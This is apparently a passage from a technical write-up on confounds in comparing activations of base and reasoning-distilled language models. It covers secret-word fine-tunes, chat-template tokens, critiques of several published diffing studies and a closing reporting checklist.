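$$P(\text{success}) = 1 - (1-q)^4$$

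This chance is 4% for q = 0.01, 76% for q = 0.3 and 97% for q = 0.6. Using more prompts makes the estimate of it more precise but adds no evidence about the fine-tuned model. This also explains why success rates at prefix positions were often close to 0% or 100% for a given model.

The number of fine-tuned models matters more. Suppose a prefix position reveals the word almost always for 10 of the 20 models and almost never for the rest. Counting each model once, the standard error of the 50% average is

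$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points. Treating all 400 combinations of model and prompt as independent would give 2.5 points, which is far too confident. Even 20 may be generous, because the models share a parent and a training recipe.

The same problem affected other parts of the study. While training the describing model further, Blasi Núñez and colleagues tracked its success on seven fine-tuned models in two training runs. At a prefix position, one model switching from failure to success in one run moved the average by one fourteenth, or about 7 percentage points. For Gemma-3-12B, they trained on differences at the word "a", a prefix position. The 840 secret-word training examples therefore contained only six distinct vectors, one for each model, which may be one reason for Gemma's smaller gain.

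It also affected their test of another method, in which an automated investigator received descriptions of the first 11 tokens of each prompt by default. For Qwen2.5-7B, those tokens always belonged to the default system prompt, so the investigator would have read about the same vectors 20 times. The researchers gave it descriptions of the whole prompt instead.

The vector at a prefix position is exact apart from rounding, so running each model once is enough to measure it. But a single measurement can't show whether the finding would hold for another system prompt or another training run. Rewording the system prompt gives new measurements at later positions, but not at the three tokens that open Qwen's system turn, because they come before the wording. Getting more evidence at those three tokens requires more fine-tuned models, ideally including some trained on the same word with a different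 random seed.

### Why chat tuning can leave no trace on plain text

Fine-tuning can teach a model to represent its secret word before the user has written anything. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* explains such signals as a form of overfitting. If every training example shares a topic, the model can improve its predictions by representing that topic all the time.

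The study tested this on models trained on false facts. Let δ be the average activation difference at an early position. At every position in the text, the test replaces the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along δ with the corresponding part from the original model:

$$\tilde{h}_B = h_B - \frac{\delta\,\delta^{\top}}{\|\delta\|^2}\,(h_B - h_A)$$

This made the fine-tuned models worse at predicting their own training text, so the direction had been contributing to those predictions. On ordinary text, the Qwen and Llama models improved, as one would expect if the direction came from overfitting. The Gemma model became slightly worse, but control directions had a similar effect on it. The same test could show whether a difference found at template tokens affects a model's behaviour.

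Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents made the traces much weaker. With equal numbers of ordinary and training documents, the automated investigator could no longer reliably identify even the broad topic. Prefix positions may therefore reveal much less about a model trained on varied data than about the secret-word models.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found minimal or no detectable traces of ordinary chat tuning. The study also compared two base models with chat models trained on false facts, so the difference included both the false facts and the larger change from chat tuning. The signal was weaker than when the chat model was the reference, but the investigator identified the false facts about as well.

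This is compatible with the Gemma 2 2B results, where chat training had clear effects at template tokens, because the difference lens is run on plain text without a chat template. The lens is good at finding a topic that the model represents constantly, but chat tuning covers many topics and teaches behaviour for conversations, much of which may appear only after a role marker. A difference at a template token can therefore be real even if the lens finds no trace of it on plain text.

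Chat tuning also makes it harder to judge the words recovered from a difference. The study uses a language model to decide whether those words are relevant to the training data. "Stocks" is good evidence of training on financial advice, but "assistant" could refer to a chat model's behaviour or to a role name in its template. Structural words like this shouldn't count as evidence of learned behaviour without a further test, such as changing the user's message.

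A special token can produce misleading words even when the training has nothing to do with chat. For one model trained on false claims about an "ignore below" comment, reading the beginning-of-sequence marker produced many coding words, which inflated the relevance score. The study excluded that model from its main comparison of recovered words.

### Familiarity in the running example

The table applies the familiarity condition to several comparisons with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. In each comparison, both models receive the same token ids in the distilled models' format.

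| Other model | Does the earlier model know the template? | What a difference at a template token contains |
|---|---|---|
| a later fine-tune of the distilled model that keeps its template | yes | the effect of the later fine-tuning |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its parent | no | reasoning training and learning the markers |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | no, and it uses two of the marker ids to open and close turns | the same, plus the old uses of those ids and other differences between the two Qwen models |
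| a control model trained on the format without reasoning | yes | mainly the reasoning training |

A researcher can keep the template tokens in the first and last comparisons and report them separately from the content tokens. In the other two comparisons, a difference at a marker is a reason to train the control model or look for the same change at content tokens, but it isn't by itself evidence of reasoning.

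The public adapter for the distilled 1.5B model is an example of the first row. If the researcher uses the same template revision for the adapted and original models, a difference at the think tag comes from the adapter's training.

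## Checking published comparisons of reasoning-distilled models

Readers must judge a published comparison from the paper and perhaps some code, usually without the token ids that each model received. They can check for most format problems by asking which parent model the researchers used, which tokenizer and chat template (including its revision) they applied to each model, at which token positions they measured activations, and which controls they ran.

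Four studies of DeepSeek's distilled models give quite different answers. Baek and Tegmark (*Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, 2025) and Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, 2025) trained crosscoders on distilled models and their base models. Venhoff and colleagues steered base models toward reasoning. Hu, Ward and colleagues (*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, 2026) isolated the changes in one part of the network. Their study is the best documented of the four.

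| | Baek and Tegmark | Venhoff and colleagues | Troitskii and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | exact checkpoint unstated | direct parents | Llama-3.1-8B, the direct parent | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the direct parent |
| Tokenizer | unstated | unstated | unstated | probably DeepSeek's, judging by the markers listed |
| Template | unstated | native for reasoning models, plain text for base and steered models | DeepSeek's for the distilled model, unstated for the base model | DeepSeek's, with think tags |
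| Positions | all tokens | tokens where the base and reasoning models disagree | the token before "wait" | all tokens, with template positions labelled |
| Controls | removing and adding features | random vectors, categories and positions, for two model pairs | adding and subtracting features | a model with mixed weights, and random features |

None of the four gives the template's revision.

### Unique features in the distilled Qwen models

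Baek and Tegmark compared the 1.5B, 7B and 14B distilled Qwen models with base models of the same size. Their crosscoders had 32,768 features and used the activations entering the middle layer. Half of the training text was 200 million tokens from OpenThoughts-114k, which contains DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on mathematics, science and code. The other half was 200 million tokens of general text. For each feature they compared the lengths of its two directions:

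$$\text{NRN} = \frac{\|d^B\|_1}{\|d^A\|_1 + \|d^B\|_1}$$

This normalized relative norm is 0.5 for a feature whose directions are equally long in both models and approaches 1 for a feature specific to the distilled model. Most features were close to 0.5. Those nearest to 1 included features for self-reflection, often with the word "wait", and for checking a calculation.

R1 puts its reasoning between think tags, but Baek and Tegmark don't say whether the training text kept them. If it did, what each model read depends on the tokenizer:

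| Tokenizer | Distilled model reads | Base model reads |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's for both | the tag as several ordinary tokens | the same tokens |
| DeepSeek's for both | one think tag | box_start, because DeepSeek reused its id |
| each model's own | one think tag | several ordinary tokens |

If both models were run with Qwen's tokenizer, their tokens match, but the distilled model never receives its real tag. If both used DeepSeek's, the crosscoder could learn a feature for the tag that looks specific to the distilled model. If each model used its own tokenizer, every token after the tag would be misaligned, which is unlikely here because the crosscoders learned so many shared features.

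Tags would be rare in any case. If the average transcript had 5,000 tokens, the reasoning text would contain about 80,000 tags, or 0.04% of its tokens. That is still enough to train a feature or two. Baek and Tegmark had a language model label only the 100 features at each end of the scale, so a few format features could make up a noticeable share of the labeled features.

The self-reflection and verification features would probably still appear if the tags were removed. In the published examples they activate in the middle of a solution, such as at a "Wait" after the coordinates of a triangle's orthocenter. It is less certain that they are unique to one model, because the crosscoder's training penalized long directions, which Minder and colleagues found can make shared features look model-specific. Removing the tags would not fix this problem. The format could also affect the average NRN,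 which counts every feature, including any that represent the format.

The choice of parent can matter more than the tags, since the 1.5B and 7B models descend from Qwen's mathematics models, not its general ones. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) provides an example, although it measures entropy (uncertainty about the next token) instead of activations. With the tokenizer and contexts held fixed, a correlation between two entropy measures was about 0.558 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.669 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 0.661 for the distilled model. The mathematics model already showed the whole rise of 0.103 from the general model to the distilled one, but someone who compared only the general and distilled models might attribute that rise to distillation.

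This can't easily explain Baek and Tegmark's result on size. They found the highest average NRN in the 14B model, which descends from a general model. Using general models as the reference for the two smaller ones would have added the effects of mathematics training to their differences and probably raised their averages.

Some researchers deliberately choose a different reference. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compares all six distilled models with instruction-tuned models, to separate reasoning from the ability to follow instructions. This is reasonable for its behavioural question. In an activation comparison, however, if a distilled model's parent was not instruction-tuned, the difference would also include the effect of instruction tuning with its sign reversed.

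### Removing and adding the features

Baek and Tegmark tested whether the features affect the models' output. For each of several words, such as "Wait", "Therefore" and "Alternatively", they set to zero the features with an NRN above 0.5 that fired most often on that word, then measured the change in the word's score. The score dropped sharply in the distilled model and hardly changed in the base model.

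Part of this contrast follows from how the features were selected. Setting feature j to zero removes $f_j d_j^A$ from the base model and $f_j d_j^B$ from the distilled model. If a feature has an NRN of 0.9, the distilled model's vector is nine times as long as the base model's, so a smaller effect in the base model is expected. For features just above 0.5, the two vectors are almost the same length. Removing vectors of equal length from both models would make the test fairer. The drop in the distilled model is good evidence that the features contribute to its output, whatever input the base model received.

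In the steering test, adding one feature's direction made the distilled model deliberate at length over "What is 5-1?" Adding another made it answer a number-sequence question with less checking. These results don't involve the base model, so they don't depend on how it processed the think tags, though the examples all begin with the distilled model's own tag. Baek and Tegmark don't report a control using a random vector of the same norm. That control would help because the longer answer also contains mistakes, at one point giving 1 as the result, and some of its length could come from disrupting the model.

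Their last experiment measured how well the activations of single-token words form analogies, without any reasoning text. The distilled model did better than its base model at 14B but generally worse at 1.5B. The main risk here is that activations at the first position are unusual. If each model read the words one at a time under its tokenizer's default settings, the word would come first only in the base model, so it would be worth repeating the test with the words in the middle of a sentence.

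### Steering base models toward reasoning

Venhoff and colleagues asked whether base models already have the skills that reasoning models use. They sorted the sentences in a reasoning model's transcripts into categories, such as restating the problem or doing arithmetic, and learned a steering vector for each. While the base model wrote its answer, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which vector to add and when. They then calculated how much of the gap in accuracy the steering closed:

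$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

The table gives the recovery on three sets of mathematics problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero is a family of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 base models. QwQ had both kinds of training.

| Reasoning model | GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
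| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 22.2% | 18.3% | 15.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | 83.0% | 95.3% | 107.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 87.8% | 49.7% | 49.1% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly changes when a model uses its existing skills, while distillation also changes the skills themselves. They think larger base models recover more of the distilled models' gains because these base models already have more of the teacher's capabilities. They add that the low recovery for distilled models could also come from limitations in their method for learning the vectors.

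The base and steered models read identical prompts, so the prompt can't explain the steered model's gain. But the format could still have affected the steering vectors, which were trained to reproduce text that the reasoning models wrote under their own templates. All the reasoning models were told to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, but only the Open-Reasoner-Zero models were also told to put it between answer tags.

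This extra instruction may have made their transcripts easier to imitate in a way that raises accuracy. A base model that calculates correctly but never states an answer gets no credit, so a vector that makes it state one would raise its accuracy. For Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B, the category "Answer Declarations" accounted for 32% of the steered positions on GSM8K and 28% on MATH500. For the 1.5B model, a similar category accounted for 18% on GSM8K. None of the distilled models had such a category among its three most common.

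It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 7B and 32B Open-Reasoner-Zero models didn't have one in their top three either, yet they recovered 88% and 94% of the gap on GSM8K. Their most common categories were mostly about calculation.

Comparing QwQ with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B partly tests whether DeepSeek's format lowers recovery. The two models share a base model and received the same added instruction, but QwQ's template uses Qwen's turn markers and its think tags have new ids. Their average recovery was almost identical, at about 20%, so DeepSeek's markers and reused ids are probably not the reason for the low recovery. The effect of the answer-tag instruction remains untested, because every Open-Reasoner-Zero model had it and no other model did. Retraining the vectors on Open-Reasoner-Zero transcripts written without the instruction would test this.

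Similarly, Venhoff and colleagues ran the controls only on two Open-Reasoner-Zero models, where the full method recovered about 77% on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing the category at random reduced this to 20–28%, and random vectors made the models worse than no steering. This is good evidence that the vectors matter for those two models. But on the same benchmarks, the full method recovered only 20% and 23% for the two larger distilled models, about as much as random categories did for the Open-Reasoner-Zero models. Without the random-category control on the distilled models, it's hard to tell how much of their recovery came from choosing the right category.

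Recovery percentages also depend heavily on how well the base model does in the test. In the first version of the paper, steering Qwen2.5-32B toward its distilled counterpart recovered 81.8% of the gap on GSM8K. In the revised version it recovered 31.8%:

| Version | Base | Steered | Reasoning | Gain from steering | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 92.6% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 1.8 points | 81.8% |
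| revised | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 9.0 points | 31.8% |

Steering raised the score by five times as many points in the revised version, yet the recovery percentage is less than half as large. The unsteered base model's score fell by 23 points although its weights were the same, so the test must have changed, perhaps in its prompt, length limit or grading. A recovery percentage is hard to interpret without the three scores used to calculate it and the prompts that produced them.

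### Activations just before "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues looked for features that make the distilled Llama 8B model more or less likely to write "wait". They trained a crosscoder on the residual stream after layer 15 and took transcripts that stopped just before the word. At the last token of each, they estimated how much feature j contributed to the probability of "wait", M:

$$\hat{m}_j = f_j \,\big(d_j^B \cdot \nabla M\big)$$

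Here $\nabla M$ is the direction in which a small change to the distilled model's activation would raise M fastest. They averaged the estimates over 620 transcripts and studied the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring features. The top features fired mostly on words such as "wait" and "but", where the model went back over a step. The bottom features fired when it restarted from an earlier step, expressed uncertainty or concluded.

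This design is less sensitive to format changes than an average over whole prompts. The token before "wait" is ordinary text, so no marker is paired with a word. The bracket in the formula comes entirely from the distilled model and $f_j$ is never negative, so only the distilled model determines whether a feature counts as promoting or suppressing "wait". The base model's input can change $f_j$ and therefore the size of the score, which may affect which features make the lists.

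The template could still confound the comparison, because the token before "wait" can attend to the start of the prompt. The published example begins with DeepSeek's markers and an opening think tag, but Troitskii and colleagues don't say whether the base model was given them too. Either the base model processed an unfamiliar format, or its context differed from the distilled model's. This matters most for the classification of features as base-only, shared or specific to the distilled model, which they advise readers to take "with a grain of salt" because of known problems with crosscoders.

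The steering results also need a random-vector control. On 100 problems from MATH500, adding any one of four features, three from the bottom list and one from the top, lengthened the median response by 21% to 45%. Accuracy stayed between 79% and 84% with the bottom-list features, close to the original 81%, but fell to 61% with the top-list feature. Since features from both lists lengthened the response, some of the effect may come from disturbing the model.

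### Template features that help produce "wait"

The work of Hu and colleagues shows that the start of the prompt can matter even after a thousand tokens of reasoning. They compared the distilled 7B model with its direct parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using transcoder adapters. These are sparse networks that run alongside the parent's feed-forward layers and learn what training changed in them:

$$\text{feedforward}_A(h) + T(h) \approx \text{feedforward}_B(h)$$

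T is the adapter, with 8,192 features in each of the 28 layers. The attention layers and embedding rows come from the distilled model, so the adapted model embeds DeepSeek's markers with the rows DeepSeek trained for them, and no think tag is treated as box_start. However, the method can't capture what changed in the attention layers or embeddings.

Hu and colleagues trained the adapters on 50,000 transcripts, about 380 million tokens. A language model classified only 8.6% of a sample of features as specific to reasoning, compared with 48% as general language and 37% as technical content.

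They then traced one prediction. After about 1,100 tokens on a competition problem, the model had correctly worked out the answer, 70, and its most likely next word was "Wait". The largest contributions to that prediction came from features that promote hesitation words. These in turn received input from "template features", which fire on formatting tokens in the prompt. The proposed answer contributed almost nothing, and no feature seemed to be checking it.

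Hu and colleagues searched systematically and found 4,812 hesitation features and 811 template features. They classed a feature as template if at least 80% of its strongest examples were at the same position, out of six they considered: the begin-of-sentence, user and assistant markers, the opening think tag, the line break after it, and the first content token after that. They then removed both groups from the adapter, or added them to a hybrid made of the distilled model with its parent's feed-forward layers.

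| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| full adapter | 5.5 |
| adapter without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| adapter without hesitation or template features | 0.5 |
| hybrid | near 0 |
| hybrid with template features | 0.2 |
| hybrid with hesitation features | 1.5 |
| hybrid with both | 8.2 |

The last four rows form a crossed design for features. Taking the hybrid's own rate as zero, the interaction is

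$$8.2 - 1.5 - 0.2 + 0 = 6.5$$

so most of the effect appears only when both groups are present. Changing even 50,000 random features did less. An analysis that left out the template positions would have missed 811 features that have a large effect on the reasoning text, and a comparison on plain text might never have activated them.

This doesn't prove that the template features represent reasoning. The parent had not learned DeepSeek's format, so some of these features may only help the parent's feed-forward layers process the markers. This is most likely at the begin-of-sentence position, because later tokens often attend heavily to the first token. Adding the features for one position at a time would help distinguish a signal to start reasoning from help with processing the markers. So would repeating the experiment with a control model that has learned the template but not reasoning.

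The hybrid also helps test whether the changed embedding rows produce the reasoning behaviour. It has all of those rows and the distilled model's attention, but its responses were only about 1,200 tokens long and rarely showed hesitation, so these changes are not enough to produce the behaviour. They could still contribute more than this result suggests, because combining weights from two models seems to have damaged the hybrid. Its text became repetitive in 31.6% of responses, compared with 0.2% for the distilled model. Examples in the prompt reduced its accuracy, and retraining its rescaling weights made little difference.

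The missing template revision matters little here, because a complete transcript has the same tokens whether the template or the model supplied the opening tag, as long as the tag appears once. The benchmark scores are less well matched. The parent's prompt included worked examples, and its answers were generated by taking the most likely token at each step. The other models had no examples, and their answers were sampled. The difference in prompting therefore affects the finding that the adapters recover 50% to 90% of the accuracy gain, but not the counts of "wait" in the table.

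### A reporting checklist

1. **Models.** Name both checkpoints and their revisions. If the reference isn't the direct parent, list the other training that separates the two.
2. **Token ids.** Name the tokenizer used for each model and publish one complete list of ids per condition, including a transcript with think tags.
3. **Prompts.** Print everything each model read, with the template revision, system prompt, worked examples and any instruction about the answer's format.
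4. **Positions.** State which tokens the analysis includes and how it treats the first position. Report template and content tokens separately.
5. **Format features.** Count the features that fire mainly on template tokens, and repeat the main result without them.
6. **Raw scores.** Give the scores behind every recovery percentage, with the length limit and grading method.
7. **Controls.** Run the same controls on every group of models that the conclusion compares. For steering, include a random vector of the same length.
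8. **Format effect.** Run at least one model on both formats, or use the full crossed design if the two models normally read different templates.
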